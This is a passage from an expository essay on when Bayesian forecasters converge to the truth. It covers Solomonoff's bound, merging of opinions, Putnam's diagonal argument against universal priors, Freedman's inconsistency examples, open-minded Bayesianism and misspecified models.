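Even if the posterior of $\mu$ does not tend to zero, it may not tend to one. It tends to one only if an infinite record is enough to tell $\mu$ apart from each of its rivals, meaning that for each rival $\nu$ there is an event with probability one under $\mu$ and probability zero under $\nu$. If $\mu$ is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and $\nu$ is a fair coin, one such event is that the long-run frequency of heads is 0.7.

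Lévy's theorem gives a short proof that the posterior for $\mu$ tends to one with probability one under $\mu$. Let $A$ be the event that all the events separating $\mu$ from its rivals occur. Because there are countably many rivals, $A$ has probability one under $\mu$. Whatever the record so far, $\mu$ gives $A$ probability one and every rival gives it zero, so the agent's probability for $A$ equals its posterior for $\mu$. By Lévy's theorem, the agent is certain that this probability will approach the truth value of $A$. By dominance, this convergence also has probability one under $\mu$, where the truth value of $A$ is almost surely one.

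If even one rival fails the condition, the posterior of $\mu$ has a positive chance of leveling off below one. This happened with the coin that turns fair after its first tails, where the posterior stopped at 32/59.

### Solomonoff's bound

Forecasts do better than posteriors, because a rival that the data can't separate from the truth does no lasting harm to them. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s, published the central result in 1978. It measures the error at each step by relative entropy,

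$$D_t=\sum_a \mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a\mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the record before step $t$ and $a$ ranges over the possible next symbols. This is the extra penalty that the true process leads one to expect from using the mixture's forecast instead of the true one. It is zero when the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise.

The proof is short. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before, so the logarithms of those one-step ratios add up to the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole record. Taking expectations under $\mu$ and then applying dominance gives, for any number of steps $n$,

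$$\mathbb E_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_t=\mathbb E_\mu\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\ \le\ \ln\frac1w .$$

The right side doesn't depend on $n$, so the same bound holds for the infinite sum. A sum of nonnegative terms with a finite expectation is finite with probability one, so its terms converge to zero. The agent's forecasts of the next symbol therefore converge to the true probabilities with $\mu$-probability one.

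For binary data, relative entropy translates into ordinary error through Pinsker's inequality, one of several relations between measures of distance that appear in Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*. The squared difference between the two forecasts of a 1 is at most half the relative entropy, and so

$$\mathbb E_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln\frac1w .$$

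If the true hypothesis has prior weight $w = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, then $\ln(1/w)$ is about 13.9, and the total expected squared error over the infinite future is at most about 6.9. Each forecast that misses by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such misses is at most about 693. Cutting the prior weight to one in a trillion would only double these bounds, because they are proportional to $\ln(1/w)$.

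The guarantee is stronger when the true process is deterministic. Suppose it produces one fixed sequence of bits, and the agent always guesses the bit it considers more probable. Leike argues in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can guess wrong only if the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability the mixture assigns to the bits so far, which by dominance never falls below $w$. With $w=2^{-20}$, the agent makes at most 20 mistakes in total.

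Even someone who knows a random process perfectly makes mistakes predicting it, so the fair comparison is with that person. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time guesses heads every time and is wrong on 30% of tosses. Another of Leike's bounds limits the extra mistakes to $\ln(1/w)$ divided by the distance between the true probability and one half. For $w=2^{-20}$, that is 13.9 divided by 0.2, or at most about 69 extra mistakes over an infinite run of tosses.

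A similar bound holds for decisions. Suppose that each choice leads to a loss between 0 and 1, depending on what happens next, and that the agent always picks the option with the lowest expected loss according to its mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the square roots of the agent's total expected loss and the informed person's then differ by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$, which is about 5.3 for our weight. If the informed person's total expected loss is 100, the agent's is at most about 233. If the informed person's is 10,000, the agent's is at most about 11,081. The agent's extra loss can be large relative to the informed person's loss at first, but it becomes a small percentage as the informed person's loss grows. This result assumes that the choices don't affect what the agent observes next.

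### Merging with the true process

Solomonoff's bound concerns one step at a time. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers the whole future. If the true process is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, then with probability one according to $\mu$

$$\sup_A\big|\xi(A\mid x_{1:n})-\mu(A\mid x_{1:n})\big|\ \longrightarrow\ 0,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, point out that a prior with positive weight on $\mu$ meets the condition.

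With positive weight there is also a fairly direct way to see why the theorem holds. Write $W_n$ for the posterior of $\mu$ after $n$ observations and $W_\infty$ for the limit that it eventually reaches. The agent's joint probability that $\mu$ is true and $A$ will happen is $W_n\,\mu(A\mid x_{1:n})$. One can also calculate it by averaging $W_\infty$ over the possible futures in which $A$ happens. If $W_\infty$ were always equal to $W_n$, that average would be $W_n\,\xi(A\mid x_{1:n})$. The two forecasts of $A$ can therefore differ only as far as the posterior still has some way to move:

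$$\sup_A\big|\xi(A\mid x_{1:n})-\mu(A\mid x_{1:n})\big|\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb E_\xi\big[\,|W_\infty-W_n|\ \big|\ x_{1:n}\big]}{W_n}.$$

By Lévy's theorem, the movement the agent still expects shrinks to zero. The denominator almost surely doesn't, because for any $c > 0$ the chance that the posterior ever falls below $c\,w$ is at most $c$. So the fraction goes to zero. On this account, forecasts merge because the posterior of the truth converges, whether its limit is 1 or 32/59.

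Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than positive prior weight. The ratio $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ may be arbitrarily large on some records, provided that it stays bounded along almost every sequence $\mu$ produces. The condition is still demanding because it applies to every event, including those that no finite record could settle. It also cannot be weakened much. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that if an agent gives every finite record a positive probability and its forecasts merge with the true ones, then the true process must be absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's beliefs.

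Merging depends on countable additivity. The agent from the previous section divides its belief between zeros forever and a single 1 at no particular time. It gives zeros forever a prior weight of 1/2 but never merges with that truth. Pomatto and colleagues show that an opinion fails to merge with some compatible truth exactly when it is a blend of two different opinions that agree about every finite record, as this agent's is. Solomonoff's bound still holds because it involves only finite records, and when the truth is zeros forever, the agent forecasts each bit perfectly from the start.

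### Forecasts that are right about the near future

The agent who uses Laplace's rule, with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, comes to forecast the next toss correctly, but its probabilities for the whole future never merge with the true ones. Dominance explains both facts. If the bias is 0.7, the mixture's probability for a typical record of $n$ tosses is smaller than the true probability by a factor that grows roughly like $\sqrt n$. The total relative entropy therefore grows without bound, but it rises by only about 2.3 nats each time the number of tosses increases a hundredfold, which is slow enough for the error at each step to vanish.

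The failure to merge is usually illustrated with an event defined on infinite sequences, such as "the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7", but the agent also stays wrong about some finite questions. Suppose it has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and has to forecast the number of heads in the next 100. The true standard deviation is about 4.6, while the agent's forecast has one of about 6.4, because the agent is also unsure of the bias. After 10,000 tosses it knows the bias far better, yet its forecast for the next 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 65, where the true figure is 46. The agent's standard deviation is always about 40% too large when it forecasts as many tosses as it has already seen.

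In 1994, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed a notion of agreement that leaves such questions out. Forecasts merge weakly if they converge for the next observation or, equivalently, for any number of upcoming observations fixed in advance. In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky weakened the requirement further, to accuracy most of the time.

An example that Leike takes from Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter shows the difference between these two weaker notions. The true process produces only 1s. The forecaster predicts a 1 with certainty at nearly every step, but at increasingly rare steps it gives a 1 a probability of only one half. It is off by 0.5 infinitely often, so its forecasts don't merge weakly with the truth, but these errors become so rare that its average error goes to zero.

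| Notion | Which forecasts converge | A sufficient condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Those of every event in the whole future | Absolute continuity | Three coins, one of them the true one |
| Weak merging | Those of any fixed number of next observations | The ratio $\xi(x)/\mu(x)$ changes by a factor closer and closer to one at each step | Uniform prior over a coin's bias |
| Almost weak merging | The same, on average over time | $\xi(x)$ falls behind $\mu(x)$ more slowly than exponentially | Forecaster with ever rarer doubts |

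The weaker notions are good enough for many purposes. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) shows that if agents choose the best strategy according to forecasts that merge weakly with the truth, and are patient enough, their strategies are nearly optimal against the true process. The weaker notions are also related to calibration, which can be checked without knowing the true probabilities, for example by seeing whether it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* that several notions of merging are equivalent to notions of calibration of this kind.

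For agents and processes whose probabilities a program can calculate, Huttegger and colleagues also identify the sequences on which this convergence happens. They show that, under two standard definitions of randomness, a sequence is random for a process exactly when the relative entropies of suitably compatible forecasters have a finite sum on it.

### Two agents with different priors

The idea that evidence brings people's opinions closer together is older than these theorems. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, finds it in Bruno de Finetti's work of 1937 and Leonard Savage's book of 1954, and describes Blackwell and Dubins's theorem as apparently the first general result. One can derive agreement between two agents from that theorem by replacing the true process with the second agent's mixture.

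In the three-coin example, one agent has equal weights and the other has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each of the first agent's weights is at least 0.41 times the second's, so the first mixture dominates the second with that constant. By Solomonoff's bound, the total squared gap between their forecasts that the second agent expects is then at most about 0.44. In the other direction the constant is 0.3 and the first agent expects a total of at most about 0.60, so neither agent expects much lasting disagreement.

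Each agent expects their forecasts to merge, but this expectation may be wrong. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) stresses that, on the Bayesian reading, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about what one forecaster believes will happen to the two sets of forecasts. Concluding that the agents really will agree requires an assumption about the process that generates the data. It is enough for both priors to give the true process positive probability, because each agent's forecasts then merge with the true probabilities and therefore with the other's.

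In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage gave working researchers a version for finite data, which they called stable estimation. If the data constrain a quantity much more tightly than the prior did, and the prior is fairly even over the region the data favour and not enormously higher elsewhere, then the posterior is close to what a flat prior would have given.

For example, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, Laplace's forecast for heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A more opinionated agent begins as if it had already seen two heads and eight tails. After seven heads in ten tosses, Laplace's forecast is 0.67 and the other agent's is 0.45. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are 0.700 and 0.695. The gap is always smaller than $7/n$, so it closes however the data are produced, even if someone chooses each result by hand.

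Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. These two agents give probability zero to the same events, so they expect their beliefs about the entire future to merge. Yet if the coin's bias is 0.7, neither agent's beliefs ever merge with the truth. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the same problem, a coin of unknown bias, to distinguish the merging of two agents' beliefs from learning a parameter.

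### What positive weight does not guarantee

Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error but not when the errors occur. Suppose an agent gives weight $2^{-20}$ to a coin that is fair for a million tosses and then lands heads every time, and gives the rest of its weight to an ordinary fair coin. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent's forecasts are perfect for the first million tosses. After that, it takes 20 heads in a row for the two hypotheses to become about equally probable, and the forecast is off by at least 0.1 on 22 tosses. The total squared error, all of it after the millionth toss, is about 4.8, which is within the bound of 6.9.

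The same is true for any number in place of a million. An agent that gives some probability to a switch at every possible time can't name a toss after which its forecasts will be accurate under every hypothesis. Solomonoff's mixture gives weight to every process whose probabilities a program can calculate, and it makes only a finite number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can produce. But Leike notes that its forecasts on such a sequence approach certainty more slowly than any computable function does.

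The bound also assumes that the agent fixes its hypotheses at the start. Sterkenburg and de Heide consider agents that add new ones later. In one example, a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has the true hypothesis. But new hypotheses keep arriving, each assigning probability 1 to tails on the next toss, and the agent gives each one a posterior somewhat above 1/10. Its forecast for tails then exceeds the true 1/10 by a fixed margin infinitely often, so it never converges. If only finitely many hypotheses arrive after the true one, the agent's forecasts do merge with the true probabilities. For an endless stream, Sterkenburg and de Heide propose taking the new hypotheses' prior weights from a limited reserve and treating each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability as the agent did. A hypothesis tailored to the old data then gains no advantage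 from fitting it.

Positive prior probability also doesn't ensure that the agent can identify the true hypothesis. A rival hypothesis can prevent this even if its forecasts never exactly match those of the true one. Suppose a coin lands heads on toss $t$ with probability $1/2+1/(4t)$. This differs from a fair coin's probability on every toss, but the squares of the differences have a finite sum, so by a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948, even an infinite record of tosses can't separate the two coins with certainty. If the probability is $1/2+1/(4\sqrt t)$ instead, the squares add up to infinity and the agent will eventually know which coin it has.

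Finally, all of these results compare forecasts made after the record the agent actually saw. Suppose the first toss determines which of two unfamiliar coins is used from then on, the red one after heads and the blue one after tails. If it lands heads, the agent learns the red coin's bias, but its beliefs about the blue coin may not change from the prior. The expectation in Solomonoff's bound weights each record by its true probability, so mistaken forecasts after a record with true probability zero add nothing to the total. Similarly, an agent that acts may predict the results of its usual actions perfectly and still be badly wrong about an action it has never tried.

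## Whether any prior can be rich enough

An agent gets strong guarantees if its prior gives positive weight to the true process, but no program can give weight to everything that might be true. Even a prior that puts weight arbitrarily close to every possibility can leave an agent nearly certain of something false.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent decades trying to define, by fixed rules, how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, wrote an argument against the project in the mid-1950s and published it in 1963. As Sterkenburg explains in *Universal Prediction*, Putnam set two conditions for an adequate method. It should eventually pick up any pattern that a program can generate, since our actual inductive methods would, and it should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no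 method meets both conditions. (Putnam's own version of the second condition asked for slightly less, which made the proof more involved.)

Take any program that forecasts the next bit from the bits so far, and write $P$ for its probabilities. Now build a sequence $x$ against it. At each step, run the program on the record so far and let the next bit be the one with probability at most one half, choosing 0 if both have exactly one half. The probability of a record is the product of these one-step forecasts, so

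$$P(x_{1:n})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\ \le\ 2^{-n}.$$

Suppose the forecaster is a Bayesian whose prior gives this sequence weight $w$. By dominance, the probability it assigns to the first $n$ bits is at least $w$. But that probability is also at most $2^{-n}$. If $w$ is $2^{-20}$, both bounds can hold for the first 20 steps, but at step 21 the probability is at most $2^{-21}$, which is less than $w$. Any positive weight leads to the same contradiction after enough steps, so the weight must be zero.

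The recipe for $x$ is itself a program, because it only runs the forecaster and compares two numbers. So $x$ is a computable sequence, and every computable prior leaves out at least one such sequence. Nor does the agent predict $x$ well without the hypothesis, since it never gives the bit that comes next more than an even chance. (A program may know a probability only approximately and be unable to tell which side of one half it lies on. It can still find a bit with probability at most 0.51, and the weight of $2^{-20}$ still fails at step 21.)

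The sequence can look very simple. Against the agent who uses Laplace's rule, the recipe produces 010101… Giving half of the prior to that pattern fixes this case, but the recipe then produces 10 followed by 01 repeated forever, and each further repair leaves a new sequence that the agent fails to predict.

To produce $x$, a program has to do the forecaster's computations. A forecasting program can mix over all the sequences whose $n$th bit some program can find within $n^2$ steps, because it can cut off any candidate that runs too long. The sequence that defeats this mixture must lie outside that class, so no program can find every one of its bits within the step limit. A computable prior can therefore be rich enough for worlds with limited computing power, but not for every world that could run the agent's own program. This limitation matters most when the forecaster is part of the world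 it forecasts.

Statisticians found a similar result in the 1980s. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) credits it to a 1985 paper by Oakes, which Philip Dawid connected with Putnam's argument.

Richer languages make the problem worse. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers agents who assign probabilities to sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. In the standard framework, which Gaifman and Snir introduced, every truth of arithmetic gets probability one. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. So the probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. The paper finds a weaker framework, based on what one can prove, in which definable priors exist, but those priors are still not computable.

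### Solomonoff's mixture and its price

Only countably many processes are computable, so a mixture over all of them exists mathematically, but Putnam's argument shows that no program can compute it. Solomonoff's best-known proposal enlarges the class of hypotheses until the class contains its own mixture.

Feed a universal machine, which can run any program, an endless series of fair coin tosses in place of a program, and look at what it prints. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The probability that the output begins with $x$ is therefore

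$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $p$ ranges over the shortest inputs that make the machine print $x$, meaning those with no superfluous bits at the end. Some inputs make the machine print a few bits and then run forever in silence, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. Probability leaks away, and mathematicians call $M$ a semimeasure.

A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all inputs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ whenever one of length $\ell$ prints $x$. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) describes $M$ as dominating every semimeasure that a program can approximate in this way, including every computable process. Since $M$ is itself in this class, it seems to escape Putnam's argument.

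The escape fails for the forecasts. The forecast of a 1 is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and because the approximations to both numbers rise over time, their ratio can move either way. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short proof, which uses the fact that the forecasts of $M$ converge to the truth on every computable sequence. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence that continues with 1s until the program confirms that the forecast of another 1 exceeds one half, then has a 0, then returns to 1s, and so on. The program must always confirm this eventually, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable. The resulting sequence would also be computable, but the forecast of a 1 would exceed one half just before each of its infinitely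 many 0s, so the forecasts would not converge to the truth.

A program can still produce approximations that converge to the right forecast, but nobody can tell how close the current one is. Someone who has to predict today must use one of these approximations. If a program determines which one, the resulting forecaster is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

The forecasts also depend on the choice of universal machine. For example, a machine could read the first bit of its input and, if it is 0, print a thousand 0s followed by 1s forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input, so it is universal too. If the ordinary machine gives a probability of 1/100 to the first thousand bits all being 0, then after a thousand 0s the new machine's forecasts give a probability of at least 99% that the next bit is 1. If the next bit is 0 instead,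 its forecasts from then on match those of the ordinary machine.

Defenders reply that such differences disappear with enough data. Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the mixture merges with every computable process even for terrible choices of machine. Defenders also reply that people can use computable approximations of the mixture. Neth objects in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two replies don't work together, because the convergence claim applies only to the incomputable forecasters, which nobody can use, and two computable approximations need not converge to the same forecasts.

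Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. If the aim is to succeed in every computable world, the plain mixture over computable processes does just as well as $M$, and its probabilities for the next symbol, unlike those of $M$, always sum to one. If the aim is to do as well as any method that people could use, neither mixture achieves it. He also doubts that the preference for short programs explains the success of $M$, because the guarantee comes from dominance and one can define the same class of mixtures without coin tosses or program lengths.

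Solomonoff thought the mixture could serve as a "gold standard" to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine, so the standard gives almost no guidance. This seems right about method, but the mixture is still useful as a benchmark in proofs, because it shows that an ideal forecaster incurs only a finite total loss from not knowing which computable process is the true one.

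### Priors that surround the truth and still miss it

An agent that considers a continuum of possibilities cannot give each one positive probability. It can instead give positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possibility. Freedman showed in 1963 that this is enough for convergence to the truth when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, but that it can fail when there are infinitely many.

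In a simplified example, each observation is a positive whole number, which is at least $k$ with probability $1/k$. The agent gives half its prior to a false law, under which the number is at least $k$ with probability $1/k^2$. It divides the other half among truncated copies of the true law. The $k$th copy matches the true law below $k$ and puts all the remaining probability on $k$, and its weight is proportional to $2^{-k^2}$. The probability it gives to any event concerning one observation differs from the true probability by at most $1/(k+1)$, so the prior gives positive weight to laws arbitrarily close to the true one.

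But a number above $k$ will eventually appear and refute the $k$th copy. If the largest of the first ten numbers is 10, the surviving copies have a joint prior weight of about $2^{-100}$, while the data are typically only about 20 times less probable under the false law than under the true one. So the agent is practically certain of the false law, and becomes more so as the numbers come in. The largest number seen tends to grow in proportion to $n$, so the prior weight of the surviving copies shrinks roughly like $2^{-n^2}$, up to a constant in the exponent, while the likelihood of the false law relative to the true one shrinks only like $e^{-0.3n}$, approximately.

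If the agent had left out the false law, it would have converged to the truth, because the surviving copies resemble the true law more and more closely. Adding possibilities to a prior can therefore make it worse, even if the prior is a reasonable one. For distributions over the whole numbers, a type of prior called tail-free always leads to the truth, but Freedman and Diaconis (1983) proved in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that it may fail to do so when mixed with a single extra hypothesis.

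The copies fail because they give zero probability to some events that will happen, even though they give nearly the right probability to every event. A hypothesis would eventually overtake the false law if the probability it gave to the data fell behind the truth's by only a tiny average factor per observation. The agent would avoid this trap if, however tiny the factor, it gave positive prior probability to hypotheses that fall behind no faster than that. Such hypotheses are close to the truth in relative entropy, which is a more demanding condition than being close in the probabilities they give to events.

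*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) shows that even a prior that isn't contrived can fail in an ordinary problem, measuring a quantity when the distribution of the errors is unknown. The agent has a bell-shaped prior for the quantity. For the errors, it uses a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions, centred here on the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve and adjusted so that the errors are symmetric around zero. This prior puts some probability near every symmetric error distribution. But as long as no two measurements coincide, the agent compares nearly all possible values of the quantity as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve. The only exceptions are the points exactly midway between two measurements, which get extra probability because under this prior two errors have a positive chance of being exact opposites.

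Suppose the quantity is 0 and every error lies very near 5 or −5, with equal chances. On the Cauchy assumption, a value near 4.9 fits one cluster of measurements very well and leaves the other as outliers. A value near −4.9 does the reverse, and both fit far better than 0. Midpoints between the two clusters lie near 0 and get extra probability, but as measurements accumulate, it is far too small to make up for the poor fit. The agent becomes confident in whichever of the two values is nearer the larger cluster. It switches each time the other cluster becomes larger and never settles on 0.

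None of this contradicts Doob's theorem, which allows exceptions that have prior probability zero, such as the true law in the whole-number example. Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) explains when these exceptions matter. If nature draws the parameter at random from a known distribution and the agent uses that distribution as its prior, Doob's theorem is enough. But if the parameter is fixed and the prior is just a convenient tool, it matters which values are exceptional.

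When there are finitely many outcomes, a prior can be rich enough. In *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990), Diaconis and Freedman show this for a die with $k$ sides. If an agent's prior is spread evenly enough, the posterior concentrates near the observed proportions at a known rate for every sequence of throws.

### Agents who add hypotheses as they go

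Putnam thought that learning depends on people proposing hypotheses. He described a method that always predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it.

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a Bayesian counterpart called open-minded Bayesianism. In their "vocal" version, the agent has a catch-all hypothesis for everything nobody has formulated yet, and new hypotheses take their prior probability from it. Since nobody knows what the catch-all predicts, the agent's probabilities contain unknown terms. The "silent" version drops the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses, so the agent can give a new hypothesis any posterior. A "hybrid" version follows the silent one until a new hypothesis is proposed, then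 takes that hypothesis's prior from a limited reserve of probability.

Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that these agents can fail to converge even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. The silent agent fails because it can keep giving large posteriors to new hypotheses that are false, as with the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The hybrid agent fails too. Suppose the coin is fair, the agent already has that hypothesis, and half the prior is in reserve. The first new hypothesis gets half the reserve, the next gets half of what is left, and so on, so the tenth gets a prior of $2^{-11}$. But its proposer has seen the data and can write it so that it gives every past toss a probability of 1. If the other hypotheses gave each of the last 20 tosses a probability of one half, the tenth enters with odds of at least $2^{9}$, or 512 to 1, in its favour. If it then forecasts heads with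 probability 0.9, the agent's own forecast will be close to 0.9. The proposer can repeat this forever by waiting for a few more tosses each time.

The usual theorem doesn't apply when an agent adds hypotheses over time, even if the true hypothesis always keeps its share of the prior. The agent made its past forecasts without the new hypotheses, but it now credits them with predicting data it had already seen when it added them.

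In Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair, which draws priors from a reserve and gives newcomers no credit for old data, a newcomer's posterior on entry equals its prior. A short calculation shows why this works. Let the true process $\mu$ have weight $w$ at the start, and let the $i$th newcomer take a share $p_i$ of the current total. Each entry multiplies the weight of $\mu$ by $1-p_i$, so the agent's successive forecasts satisfy

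$$P(x)\ \ge\ w\,\mu(x)\prod_i(1-p_i).$$

If the agent starts with half its prior in reserve, the product never falls below one half. The agent therefore keeps a grain of truth of at least $w/2$, and Solomonoff's bound rises by at most $\ln 2$, however many false hypotheses arrive.

This guarantee covers forecasts of the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the agent's forecasts of the whole future also merge with the truth, but they do not prove it. The guarantee also applies only once the true hypothesis has been proposed. If the agent and the source of its hypotheses together form one program, Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence on which the agent never converges. Under the repaired theorem, the agent would converge if the source ever proposed that sequence, so the source never does. Delaying the choice of hypotheses therefore doesn't let a computable open-minded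 agent cover every computable sequence.

### Convergence as a norm for choosing priors

If no prior covers everything, an agent needs a reason to choose one over another. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, proposes convergence as that reason. Bayesians usually set rules for priors and derive convergence from them, but Lin starts by requiring posteriors to converge to the truth and works backward to the priors that make this possible.

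Suppose a scientist asks whether all ravens are black and assumes that a nonblack raven, if there is one, will eventually turn up. Let $p_*$ be the prior probability that all ravens are black, and $p_k$ the probability that the $k$th raven is the first nonblack one. After $n$ black ravens,

$$P(\text{all black}\mid n\text{ black})=\frac{p_*}{1-(p_1+\dots+p_n)}.$$

Let $p_*$ be an agent's prior probability that no exception ever occurs, and let $p_k$ be its prior probability that the first exception occurs at observation $k$. As observations without an exception accumulate, the agent's probability that none will ever occur approaches one only if $p_*$ and all the $p_k$ add up to one. Requiring convergence therefore rules out an agent whose probability that an exception will eventually occur is greater than the sum of the $p_k$. Others rule out this agent by assuming countable additivity, whereas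 Lin derives countable additivity for this problem from the requirement to converge.

Lin's most ambitious example is fitting a curve to noisy data without assuming a formula for the curve. One can approximate the curve by step functions with 2, 4, 8 or more steps, where each doubling adds a level of complexity. Lin reports a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that priors uniform within each level converge to the true curve, whatever it is, only if the weight of level $k$ falls faster than $1/k!$. He takes this as a justification of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

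However, the argument depends on the uniform priors. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, also show that with a standard normal prior within each level, the agent converges to every curve as long as infinitely many levels have positive weight, so convergence doesn't require such a steep preference for simplicity.

Some Bayesians will object that the prior and conditioning already fix the posteriors, so no further norm is needed. Lin replies that coherence doesn't require agents to start with a probability for every proposition. Conditioning governs how they revise the probabilities they have, and the new norm guides them in forming the ones they lack.

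An agent with a bad prior seems stuck with it, because changing it without new evidence violates conditioning. But this problem would count equally against almost any other rule for priors. Lin treats all these norms as descriptions of an ideal state, which don't determine what an agent should do after falling short of it.

The most familiar complaint about convergence theorems is that they describe a long run no agent will live to see. Lin compares the long run to thought experiments in other areas of philosophy. It seems clear that someone who has seen an enormous number of ravens, all of them black, should be confident that all ravens are black. Since an agent's present prior determines what it would believe after conditioning on that evidence, this judgment restricts which priors it should have now. This reply explains how the long run can be relevant, but not how soon an agent's forecasts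 will become accurate.

Different problems seem to call for different kinds of convergence. No method is guaranteed to discover whether a coin is exactly fair, only to have a high chance of doing so, because any infinite sequence of tosses is logically possible whether or not the coin is fair. When the question is the coin's exact bias, there are more possible answers than finite records, so the agent can only aim for high confidence in a small interval around the truth. Lin's unifying rule is that an agent should meet the highest standard achievable in its problem.

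The rule runs into difficulty if the method must also be one a program can carry out. Suppose the standard is to converge on as many computable sequences as possible. Given any computable prior, one can split the weight equally between that prior and the sequence that Putnam's recipe builds against it. The new prior is also computable, and it gives weight to everything the old one did and to one more sequence. Every computable prior can therefore be improved on, so there is no highest standard, a case not covered by Lin's allowance for several equally high ones.

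## What happens when no hypothesis is true

Statisticians call a model misspecified when all of its hypotheses are false. An agent with such a model can still condition on its data and keeps one general guarantee about its forecasts, but its beliefs may swing forever or settle on something misleading. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, treats misspecification as the normal condition of applied work, because the probabilities people assume almost never match exactly how the data arose. With a fixed number of parameters, more data gradually removes the prior's influence but generally doesn't correct the misspecification.

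### Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin

Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3 and gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. The coin is fair. Heads is twice as probable under the 2/3 hypothesis as under the 1/3 hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are $2^{h-t}$.

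Because the coin is fair, the lead $h-t$ is equally likely to rise or fall by one on each toss. It is therefore a random walk, which almost surely visits every integer infinitely often. The agent gives the 2/3 hypothesis a probability of about 0.999 whenever heads lead by ten, and about 0.001 whenever tails lead by ten. So the agent almost surely keeps switching forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* uses a coin like this to argue that conditioning is not always the rational way to revise beliefs.

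The agent is rarely in doubt. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails typically leads by around 100, and there is about a 93% chance that one hypothesis has a posterior above 99.9%. The reversals also become rarer. On average, heads and tails are tied about 80 times in the first 10,000 tosses, but only about 800 times in the first million.

Lévy's theorem still holds here, so the agent is certain that its beliefs will converge. It gives probability zero to the counts of heads and tails being equal infinitely often, but with a fair coin this happens with probability one. The trader from the proof, who buys below 0.4 and sells above 0.6, would make unlimited money from this agent.

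The endless swings depend on an exact tie between the two hypotheses. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the evidence drifts toward 2/3 and the agent ends up nearly certain of it. But the drift takes about 2,500 tosses to match the typical random fluctuation, and for a coin with a bias of 0.500001 it takes about 250 billion. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8 and a coin with a bias of 0.6. After 50 tosses, the chance that the data fail to favour the better hypothesis, 0.8, is still about 10%. If the bias were 0.8, that chance would be negligible.

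### Losing little to the best hypothesis

The limit on regret that follows from dominance doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. The mixture dominates every hypothesis $\nu$ on the agent's list with the constant $w(\nu)$, so taking minus logarithms gives, for every record $x$,

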